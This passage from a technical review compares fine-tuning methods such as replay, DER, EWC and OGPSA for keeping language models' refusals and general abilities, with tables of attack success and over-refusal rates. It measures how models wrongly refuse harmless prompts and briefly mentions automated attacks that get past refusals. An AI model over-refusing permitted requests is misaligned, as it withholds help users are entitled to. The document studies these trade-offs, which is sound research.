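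DER needs few stored examples. With 10% harmful data, cutting its memory from 250 refusals to 50 raised the ASR on mathematics from 2.3% to 3.5%. On two other models fine-tuned on GSM8K, the ASR was 83.7% with SFT and 7.1% with DER for Mistral, and 78.8% with SFT and 4.0% with DER for a small Gemma model. Learning without forgetting had an ASR of 12.5% on Mistral, but its mathematics score was 13 points below SFT's, while DER's was less than 2 points below.

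A drawback of DER is that the model refuses some harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues trained models on mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, then measured how often they refused harmless prompts that look dangerous. The refusal rate was 14.4% with DER, 18.0% with Lisa, 3.0% with learning without forgetting and 1.3% with SFT. SFT is a poor reference point because that model also fulfilled 76.7% of harmful requests. A better comparison would be the model just before it was trained on the customer's data, but Alssum and colleagues do not report its refusal rate. The model may already have made some of these wrong refusals before that training, and DER would preserve them along with the correct ones.

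### Replaying refusals or the original outputs

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two things that replay can hold fixed. They used LoRA to fine-tune chat versions of Mistral (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on three tasks in a row: code completion, German summaries and science questions. They added the same 500 safety prompts to each task's 5,000 examples. Of these prompts, 350 were harmful and 150 were harmless but looked suspicious.

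Plain replay trained the model on refusals to the harmful prompts and helpful replies to the others. DER instead trained it to match the original model's output scores, and DER++ did both. The table gives averages over three task orders. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest contain harmless requests that look dangerous, and OR-Bench-Hard is by far the harder for Llama.

| Model and protection | ASR | Refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Refused, XSTest |
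|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Mistral, none | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral, plain replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Mistral, DER | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, DER++ | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama, original | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama, none | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama, plain replay | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama, DER | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama, DER++ | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

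DER kept each model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral fulfilled about half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and nearly half after. This explains why DER's ASR was much lower in the tests by Alssum and colleagues, whose model had just finished dedicated safety training.

Plain replay preserved the old refusals, but it also made the model more likely to refuse requests, both harmful and harmless, that the original Mistral would have fulfilled. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had chosen harmful prompts for replay that the original model already refused. DER stops changing the model once its scores on these prompts match the original model's, but plain replay keeps making refusals more probable.

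Including more harmless prompts in the memory reduced wrong refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used DER++ on Mistral with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In two task orders, the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while the attack success rate rose by 5 points and 1 point, respectively. Alssum and colleagues stored only harmful prompts, which may have contributed to DER's wrong refusals in their study.

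A company that measured only task performance would miss these side effects. Mistral's average code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, but its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard ranged from about 4% to 66%.

Task order had a large effect on unprotected models. Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six orders. Training on science questions first raised Llama's ASR to only 10.4%, but the two orders that ended with science questions produced an average final ASR of 47.7%. Testing a single order could therefore greatly overstate or understate the danger. With DER++, both models finished below their original ASR in every order, averaging 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama.

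### Protection without safety examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use no safety data and instead leave out the customer's examples that would change the model most. In each batch, they discard examples with an unusually high or low loss, then compute the size of each remaining example's gradient. They train only on the examples whose gradient size is closest to the median, which make up a fifth of the original batch.

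They tested this on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The comparison included O-LoRA, which keeps each task's LoRA correction at right angles to the earlier ones. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the stages of training.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
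| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Bach and colleagues write that EWC worsened safety on Llama 3.1, but this table shows a slight improvement, from 44.2% to 40.2%. EWC scored worse than no protection (31.0% against 27.8%) on HarmBench, a broader test that includes attempts to trick the model, but that gap is smaller than the reported spread of EWC's results (6.7 points). On Qwen 2.5, EWC more than halved the ASR.

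The EWC results are hard to generalise. Llama's ASR under EWC was 40.2% in the main task order, but 15.5% and 12.8% in two other orders. Bach and colleagues do not report λ, the strength of the penalty. They also describe EWC as protecting weights that matter for tasks, which suggests that they estimated the Fisher values on earlier tasks instead of refusals. If so, there was little reason to expect the penalty to protect safety.

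Selecting examples at random also lowered the ASR on all three models, so part of the benefit of gradient selection probably comes from training on less data. The rest seems to come from avoiding abrupt changes of style. In a sample of general instructions, the answers with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with mid-sized gradients. Chat models tend to write at length, so they assign very short answers a low probability, which produces large gradients. The method may therefore discard some of the most useful examples for a customer who wants short labels. It also makes training take about 50% longer.

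The KL penalty hardly helped in these tests, but Alssum and colleagues found that learning without forgetting, which also needs no safety data, worked well on clean data. The KL penalty limits changes to the model's output probabilities, and learning without forgetting does the same for its internal values. The two penalties may also have differed in strength, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the gap in results.

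In another comparison, safety examples worked better than EWC. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained the Llama 2 chat model on medicine, law and code in turn. The model's combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with plain LoRA, 52.1 with EWC, and 64.8 when safety examples made up 10% of the training data. The average score on the new tasks was 62.7 with plain LoRA, 59.4 with EWC and 60.9 with safety examples.

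Their own method confines updates to directions that matter little for safety, and adds a KL penalty and occasional replay. It scored 85.2 on safety and 61.4 on the new tasks. The safety score combines three qualities, so it is not comparable with an attack success rate (ASR).

### What refusal rates measure

A company presumably wants to preserve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and respond accordingly. ASR measures only how the model responds to harmful requests. A rough measure that covers both kinds is the share of harmful requests the model did not fulfil minus the share of harmless requests it refused.

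For the original Mistral model in the replay study, the difference is 47.9 − 13.0, or about 35 points, when the harmless requests come from OR-Bench-Hard. With plain replay, it is 99.0 − 66.4, or about 33 points. By this measure, replay made Mistral more cautious about both kinds of request but no better at telling them apart. With the easier XSTest prompts, however, the difference rises from 43 to 71 points, a clear improvement.

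The results on the two benchmarks diverge even more sharply for Llama. Fine-tuning without protection widened its difference from 22 to 51 points on OR-Bench-Hard, because the original model had refused so many of the harmless requests in that benchmark. On XSTest, the same training narrowed the difference from 89 to 58 points. So whether fine-tuning made Llama worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or corrected its excessive refusals depends on which harmless requests matter to the company's customers.

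Lost refusals are also easy to restore, which suggests that fine-tuning often leaves the underlying ability in place. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Making each reply begin with an apology lowered the ASR of one Llama model from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. This result is weaker evidence, because an apology would probably make the model refuse harmless requests too.

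They also tried to locate the damage inside the model. They copied the safe model's last-layer internal values at the start of a reply into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, which they take as evidence that the last layer controls refusals. But a model computes the scores for its first token almost directly from those values, so copying them would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

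An internal measurement cannot simply replace behavioural tests either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal values on harmful and harmless prompts. In Mistral, dark experience replay (DER) kept this direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original) but left the attack success rate at 46.7%. Plain replay changed the direction much more (0.72) and reduced the attack success rate to 1.0%. In Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after DER but only 6% after plain replay, so refusals after plain replay no longer depended much on it.

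The replay results also rely on automated judges and fixed lists of harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test attackers who adapt their wording to the model, and a model that refuses a plainly worded request may still fulfil a disguised version of it.

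## Keeping general abilities during safety training

Safety training can cause forgetting. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests, or to give the answers people prefer, may get worse at translation, mathematics or following instructions exactly. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and counts it as zero if performance does not fall.

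*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) uses the term differently, for families of models in which the larger ones reason better but answer less truthfully. This compares different models, so it doesn't measure forgetting. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that studies of the tax measure several distinct things. It presents these studies as a reason to test safety and usefulness together, but not as proof that safety must make a model less useful.

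### InstructGPT's pre-training mix

The tax became well known through InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how people ranked the model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers might avoid a safety method with a high tax and use more capable but less safe models instead.

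Their remedy was replay. Training maximised

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · average of log π(z),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, and z is a text from GPT-3's pre-training data. The β term is an output penalty and the γ term is plain replay. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pre-training examples as reinforcement-learning episodes, which doubled the training time.

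The table gives results for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and the translation rows give BLEU scores for French to English. "Worked examples" means that the prompt contained solved examples of the task.

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | Supervised training only | Reinforcement learning | With pre-training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
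| SQuADv2 | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| SQuADv2 | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

With worked examples, the mix recovered most of the lost performance. Raters liked the answers about as much as before. Without worked examples, DROP scores hardly recovered, but the model with supervised training alone scored just as low, so reinforcement learning probably wasn't the main cause. Answer format may also explain part of the loss, because DROP compares the words of an answer with a short reference, and a chatty reply scores badly even when it is right.

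The output penalty could not replace the mix. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its default value in a model with 1.3 billion weights. The declines in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. The declines probably remained because the penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, few of which resembled the tests. Only 2.6% of the prompts asked closed questions, and over 96% of the data was in English.

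### Averaging the weights before and after training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared a wider range of remedies on OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion weights and public pre-training data. Over several rounds, they had the model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the answer with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily declined, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

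They tried early stopping, two kinds of distance penalty on the weights, LoRA and an output penalty, each at several strengths, and plotted the trade-off curves. Nearly all of these did worse than weight averaging, which leaves training unchanged and afterwards computes

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T,

where θ₀ and θ_T are the weights before and after preference training. By varying α, a developer can trace a whole trade-off curve from a single training run.

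Lin and colleagues found that replay did better than averaging on tests of reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They added 100 million to 1.6 billion tokens of pre-training text to 400 million tokens of new text. They suspect that the replayed text contained too little material for some abilities, since even the largest sample was only about 0.13% of the pre-training data. Bethune and colleagues found that much smaller samples were enough, but they measured only the loss on pre-training text.

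The two-weight example doesn't show why averaging should beat early stopping, since both give points on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so their average can use more features, especially in the lower layers, where different tasks need similar ones. As evidence, they report that averaging only the lowest third of the layers raised both the reward and the scores on other tasks.

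They therefore developed a version with a separate α for each third of the model. With this version, the win rate of Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight chat model, against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and they reported no measure of chance variation. The recommended average α of 0.2 is puzzling. According to the formula, it moves the model four-fifths of the way back to its old weights, yet the benefit of preference training did not shrink. Perhaps α was the share of the old weights in these experiments.

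### OGPSA: removing part of the safety gradient

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, introduces orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which constrains gradients during training instead of acting afterwards. The constraint uses reference data that represent general abilities.

1. Take a small batch from each of several reference sets and compute the gradient g_i of the loss on each batch. The main experiments used two sets of 200 examples, one of helpful answers (from the UltraFeedback collection) and one of correct factual answers (from HaluEval).
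2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors. The first is u₁ = g₁/‖g₁‖. For the second, subtract the part of g₂ that lies along u₁, which leaves v₂ = g₂ − (g₂ · u₁)u₁, and scale the result to length 1. If almost nothing is left, discard it.
3. At each training step, compute the safety gradient g and replace it with g̃ = g − Σ (g · u_j) u_j.
4. After K steps, compute new reference gradients, because the old ones go stale as the weights move.

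For example, let the reference gradients be (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient (3, 1, 2). The unit vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the corrected gradient is (0, 0, 2). Its squared length is 4, down from 14, so to first order the step makes 71% less progress on safety.

None of that sacrifice was necessary to protect the reference abilities. The original gradient has positive inner products with both reference gradients (6 and 4), so GEM would have left it unchanged. OGPSA, like orthogonal gradient descent, blocks all movement along both reference gradients. In a real model the sacrifice is usually much smaller, because two directions among billions seldom contain much of the gradient.

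Sun and colleagues prove that OGPSA takes the steepest descent direction its constraints allow. Among all unit vectors v with g_i · v = 0 for every reference gradient g_i, −g̃/‖g̃‖ lowers the safety loss fastest, provided g̃ is not zero. The proof splits the safety gradient g into g̃ and a part within the span of the reference gradients. The second part is orthogonal to every permitted v, so only g̃ affects the rate of descent, which is greatest when v points directly against g̃.

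This result holds for any set of directions, including random ones, so it can't show that the reference gradients represent general ability. It also assumes an infinitely small step and exact, current gradients, which real training does not provide. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition does not guarantee that a model's abilities will survive training.

### Results on Qwen 2.5

The main experiments started with chat models that could already refuse some harmful requests. For supervised fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 10,000 prompts with refusals as the target answers. For comparison, they either mixed in 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback or used gradient projection memory, which protects directions in each layer's inputs.

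StrongReject measures how well the model resists harmful requests disguised by two attack methods, and a higher score means a safer model. The WildChat score is the percentage of toxic requests from real users that the model refuses. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text.

| | Before | SFT | SFT with general data | SFT with gradient projection memory | SFT with OGPSA |
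|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 26.6 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.47 | 1.06 | 3.61 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Training time | – | 1h49 | 4h05 | – | 2h56 |

OGPSA recovered 5.7 of the 7 IFEval points lost during SFT, but it lowered the StrongReject score by 3.1 points and the WildChat score by 6.6. It barely improved the AdvGLUE score.

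Mixing in general data lowered the IFEval score more than plain SFT did. The UltraFeedback answers were not Qwen's own, so training on them may have taught the model a new style as well as preserving old abilities. Marek and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on public text. Sun and colleagues tried only one proportion of general data, and they did not test an output penalty on the same prompts, which would have been a stronger baseline.

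OGPSA took 61% longer than plain SFT, although the reference examples added only 11% more text. With 10,000 examples, batches of 128 and three passes through the data, training takes about 234 steps and needs only eight sets of reference gradients at K = 30. Most of the extra time probably went to storing and applying the projection across several processors.

### What lies behind the average gain

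Sun and colleagues report an average gain across ten benchmarks of 33.9% with plain SFT and 39.1% with OGPSA. They calculate each score's change as a percentage of the original model's score, then average the ten percentages, so a benchmark on which the original model scored very low can dominate the result.

OGPSA's 5.1-point lead over plain SFT in average gain comes entirely from SimpleQA. Qwen answered 3.33% of SimpleQA's questions correctly before safety training, 0.79% after SFT and 3.61% with OGPSA. The 2.82-point difference between the two methods is 85% of the original score, which adds about 8.5 points to the gap between their averages over ten benchmarks. Without SimpleQA, the average gain over the other nine would be 46.2% for plain SFT and 42.5% for OGPSA.

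WildChat has a similar influence in the opposite direction. The original model refused only 16% of those requests, so WildChat alone accounts for 30 of the 33.9 points that plain SFT gained. On average, OGPSA scored 2.0 points higher than SFT on the six general benchmarks and 2.3 points lower on the four safety benchmarks, so a simple average of all ten scores would put it 0.3 points ahead.

The same problem affects the comparison with gradient projection memory, which had an average gain of 32.6%. OGPSA led by 6.4 points, but SimpleQA contributed 7.7 points to that lead, so gradient projection memory would be slightly ahead without SimpleQA. The two methods were close on most other benchmarks.

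### Which gains are persuasive

The improvement on IFEval is the most convincing because it also appears with other models and kinds of training. Besides SFT, Sun and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and SFT followed by DPO.

| Model and training | IFEval before | IFEval, no protection | IFEval, OGPSA | StrongReject, no protection | StrongReject, OGPSA |
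|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen, DPO | 64.3 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1, SFT | 67.3 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 97.3 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1, DPO | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 97.7 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1, SFT then DPO | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

IFEval scores were higher with OGPSA in all six cases, by more than 12 points in three of them. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, but the larger gains are unlikely to be noise, because scores varied by about 3 points, without a clear trend, when only the number of reference examples changed. Scores were also higher with OGPSA after SFT on smaller Qwen models, by 6.7 points for the model with 0.5 billion weights and 2.6 points for the one with 3 billion.

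For Llama, this retention came with a drop in safety of up to 12 points on StrongReject. Gentler training might have produced a similar trade-off, and the study has no trade-off curves that could rule this out. OGPSA's strongest result is on Qwen trained with SFT and then DPO, where IFEval rose by 12 points and StrongReject rose slightly, though MMLU fell from 72.1 to 70.6.

The SimpleQA gain also appears in all six cases, so it is probably real, but it is small, at between two and three more correct answers per hundred questions. It may also have little to do with knowledge, because the SFT data contained only refusals, which could make a model decline harmless factual questions whose answers it knows.

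The results on HHH, a test of whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, are not persuasive. In the main results, Qwen trained with SFT scores 89.97 with OGPSA and 88.34 without it. Four other sets of results in the same paper list 87.07 for what should be the same setting with OGPSA, which would turn the gain into a loss. The main HHH and StrongReject scores match a run with 150 reference examples per set, while the SimpleQA score matches the run with 200, so the published row seems to combine the two runs.

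All four safety benchmarks, including the half of XSTest that the study used, contain only harmful requests, so they do not measure how often the model wrongly refuses harmless ones. Sun and colleagues also tested an attack that automatically searches for text that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It succeeded against Qwen 82% of the time before safety training, 32% after SFT and 26% with OGPSA, so the projection did not make the model more vulnerable to this attack.

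### Choosing and refreshing the reference data

Sun and colleagues recommend choosing reference data that match the abilities to be protected, with a separate direction for each ability. Their results for Qwen under SFT only partly support this advice.

| Reference data | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | 90.5 | 0.79 | 57.3 |
| Helpful answers | 91.6 | 1.16 | 58.0 |
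| Factual answers | 86.1 | 3.70 | 62.9 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 88.6 | 3.49 | 63.4 |
| Both, as two directions | 87.4 | 3.61 | 63.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.2 | 3.44 | 60.6 |

The factual answers alone protected instruction following better than the helpful answers did. Using two separate directions was no better than using one averaged direction. Even 200 mathematics problems restored the SimpleQA score, although they contain hardly any of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

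One possible explanation is that the projection mainly preserves the model's tendency to answer rather than refuse. The first few words of a response determine which it does. In a long UltraFeedback answer, those words make up a small share of the loss, so the gradient may contain little information about refusal. They make up a larger share in a short factual answer or a worked calculation. Testing this explanation would require reference answers that differ in length but not in subject.

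Refreshing the reference gradients helped. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, at the start of SFT, the model scored 58.0 on IFEval and 1.02 on SimpleQA, hardly better than without protection. Refreshing them every 5, 15 or 30 steps gave IFEval scores of 61.9, 64.1 and 63.0, so the exact interval seems to matter much less than whether they are refreshed at all.

Under DPO, more frequent refreshes also coincided with better safety. The StrongReject score was 80.6 with a refresh every two steps, 72.6 with one every five and 65.0 with one every ten. The proposition does not predict this, because to first order a projection can only slow the fall in the safety loss. IFEval was lowest (59.9) at the shortest interval, so there may be a trade-off between safety and instruction following.

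### Projection in reinforcement learning

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced NSPO, a reinforcement learning method that projects updates much as gradient projection memory does. They ran 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the original model and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix K. They then allowed updates only along eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.0005, which are directions in which those inputs have very small components. A separate safety classifier supplied the reward.

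| | Qwen 2.5, before | Qwen 2.5, NSPO | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on HarmBench | 13.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| ASR on SORRY-Bench | 41.9 | 19.5 | 34.2 | 16.8 |
| GSM8K | 81.7 | 82.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| MMLU | 71.7 | 71.7 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 94.4 | 94.3 | 96.2 | 93.2 |

Both models became much safer with little measured loss of ability, apart from a 3-point fall in Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. Without the projection, the same training markedly reduced general abilities. A KL penalty prevented most of that decline but made the models less safe. The penalty pulls the model's answers to harmful prompts back towards those of the less safe original, which would explain this result. Niu and colleagues used only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have given a better compromise.

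The projection's strength depends on how many directions it protects. As Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold had the same effect. The tests did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so they may have missed some of the drawbacks of the added safety.

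## Side-by-side comparisons of the methods

Results from different studies are hard to rank because the models, data and training settings differ along with the methods. Rongali and colleagues made an early comparison of several methods on the same models. They adapted BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT to medicine by continuing pre-training on paper abstracts and hospital notes, and tested a plain distance penalty, EWC, GEM and replay, using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text, as reference data.

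They then trained each adapted model on general and medical tasks and tested it. In the table, "general" is the score on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. "Medical" is accuracy on MedNLI, where the model judges whether one statement about a patient follows from another. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Adaptation to medical text | RoBERTa, general | RoBERTa, medical | BERT, general | BERT, medical | DistilBERT, general | DistilBERT, medical |
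|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 76.1 |
| Unprotected | 76.3 | 84.0 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 68.4 | 78.3 |
| Distance penalty | 81.8 | 80.4 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 68.9 | 75.8 |
| EWC | 81.4 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 80.9 | 69.0 | 76.3 |
| GEM | 76.6 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 78.5 | 67.8 | 78.6 |
| Replay | 79.3 | 85.4 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 68.9 | 78.5 |

Only RoBERTa forgot enough to make the comparison informative. EWC prevented 94% of its drop in SQuAD score and kept 89% of the medical gain. Replay prevented about half of the drop but gave the best medical score. GEM made almost no difference to RoBERTa's SQuAD score, and BERT's was lower with GEM than without protection. Rongali and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients weakened GEM, since each gradient came from a small batch of a very large body of text.

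The distance penalty left all three models about where they started on both medical and general questions, so it was evidently too strong to allow much learning. The same is true of EWC on DistilBERT. Rongali and colleagues attribute this to DistilBERT's smaller size, but a weaker penalty might have worked. They tested only one setting per method because each run took one to four weeks. Their appendix also gives two values for EWC's λ, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴. The larger is more plausible, given how strongly the penalty acted.

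The SQuAD scores probably understate forgetting, because each model trained on SQuAD before the test and could relearn what it had lost. In a stricter test, models that had learned question answering only from medical records had to answer SQuAD questions. The three models scored an average of 26.0 without protection, 26.9 with GEM, 29.6 with replay, 29.9 with the distance penalty and 30.1 with EWC.

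EWC also took hardly longer than unprotected training, whereas GEM and replay roughly doubled the computation. Based on these results, Rongali and colleagues recommend EWC for the larger models. That is reasonable for RoBERTa, but the results cannot show that EWC has the better trade-off curve because they cover only one strength per method.

### Curves for EWC and replay

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of both EWC and replay. They mainly studied how the optimiser used in pre-training affects later forgetting, comparing AdamW, a common version of Adam, with Muon, which makes each update to a weight matrix equally large in all singular directions. The whole study includes nearly 600 pre-training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on models with 30 to 600 million weights.

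An appendix repeats the comparison using EWC and replay to protect the model's earlier abilities. For EWC, the researchers estimated the Fisher values on 100 batches of pre-training text and set λ to 10³, 4 × 10³, 10⁴ or 4 × 10⁴. For replay, they replaced 10, 20 or 30% of the new tokens with pre-training text. They tested each λ value and replay percentage with a range of learning rates, then pooled the results into one trade-off curve for each combination of method, starting model and data set. The four data sets covered school mathematics, questions from mathematics forums, general instructions and music.

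The published curves are for models with 60 million weights. EWC and replay both reduced forgetting, but Li and colleagues compared the two optimisers under each method, not the methods with each other. The study therefore does not establish which method works better.

Which optimiser gave the better curve depended on the amount of pre-training. Without protection, AdamW's curve overtook Muon's at about 80 pre-training tokens per weight on all four data sets. With protection, the crossover sometimes came later, at 320 tokens per weight for general instructions and forum mathematics. Beyond the crossover, models pre-trained with AdamW had the better curve under both replay and EWC, except with EWC on forum mathematics at the largest amount of pre-training, 2,560 tokens per weight. Below the crossover, with replay, Muon's curve was better than AdamW's or level with it, while the results with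 EWC were mixed.

Protection during fine-tuning thus does not cancel out differences in pre-training, and a ranking of methods on one model may not hold for another. The test also favoured both methods, because it measured forgetting on the same kind of text used for replay and for computing the Fisher values.

### General ability and translation instructions

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* contains the clearest trade-off curves comparing EWC with other methods. It groups the methods by what it calls their anchor, which ties the new model to the old one. The anchor can be additional data, a model's outputs on the new training data, or the original weights. EWC belongs to the first group because its Fisher values come from additional data, in this case Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers.

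In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model on about a million sentence pairs to translate Amharic, Arabic or Spanish into English. They trained 95 versions with different methods and strengths. They measured performance on the new task with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and general ability with the average score on eight tests, including GSM8K, IFEval and programming. For each method, the table shows the Arabic run with the highest sum of the two scores.

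| Method | Translation | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.8 | 44.9 |
| SFT | 84.3 | 36.8 |
| EWC | 83.3 | 44.0 |
| Weight averaging | 83.1 | 42.8 |
| Replay of general instructions | 83.8 | 40.8 |
| KL penalty on translation inputs | 83.7 | 38.6 |
| LoRA | 83.2 | 36.5 |

EWC had the best trade-off curve between translation and general ability in all three languages. For almost every run with another method, some EWC setting scored better on both. The exceptions were a few runs, some of them plain SFT, that translated slightly better than any EWC run but scored several points lower on general ability. Liu and Chang's repaired version of EWC did not improve on the ordinary one. In Arabic it preserved general ability just as well, but its translation score was 2.4 points lower.

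For the second stage, the researchers switched to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 chat model and trained it to translate in both directions. They adjusted the best settings from the first stage only slightly, so these results are single points rather than curves. They also tested three kinds of instruction that modify a translation:

- **Formality:** the model must use a formal or informal tone. Only translations with a clear marker of tone count, so a model that ignores the instruction scores about 50.
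- **Gender:** the model must refer to a person with masculine or feminine forms, contrary to the source sentence.
- **Length:** the translation must become shorter or longer than the one the model gives without the instruction.

The table shows the results for Spanish, with the two directions of the length test averaged. The "control examples" are 1,600 translations that follow formality or gender instructions.

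| Training | Translation | General ability | Formality | Gender | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 86.6 | 51.5 | 75.3 |
| SFT | 87.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 | 17.8 | 22.9 |
| EWC, Fisher from general instructions | 87.0 | 65.1 | 55.5 | 18.2 | 32.2 |
| EWC, Fisher from control examples | 87.0 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| KL penalty on translation inputs | 86.9 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
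| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 | 72.0 | 38.5 | 49.5 |
| Replay of general instructions | 86.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 19.2 | 24.9 |
| Replay of general instructions and control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 95.1 | 78.4 | 27.5 |

EWC reduced the loss of general ability from 11.0 points to 1.7 without lowering translation quality. But the model followed formality and gender instructions no better than after plain SFT. Its small advantage in following length instructions is misleading, because the longer translations it produced on request were often bad, averaging a COMET score of 74.3.

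EWC's lead over selective projection decay in general ability comes largely from one test, DROP. The original model scored 61.5 on DROP, compared with 27.1 after fine-tuning with selective projection decay and 62.1 with EWC. On the other seven tests, the original model averaged 67.6, selective projection decay 64.9, and EWC 65.5. Selective projection decay preserved more of the translation controls than any other method that did not train on control examples, although it still lost much of them.

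### How reference data limit protection

Reference data can protect only the abilities they represent. General questions about science or programming contain little information about how to make a Spanish sentence formal, so replaying them does not train the model to keep that skill. The KL penalty covered only translation prompts, so it did not directly constrain answers to other prompts.

Replaying control examples brought formality and gender control back above their original levels, but it did not restore length control, which was missing from those examples. The average over the three controls was still 67.0, close to the original model's 71.1, because large gains in gender and formality offset the loss in length.

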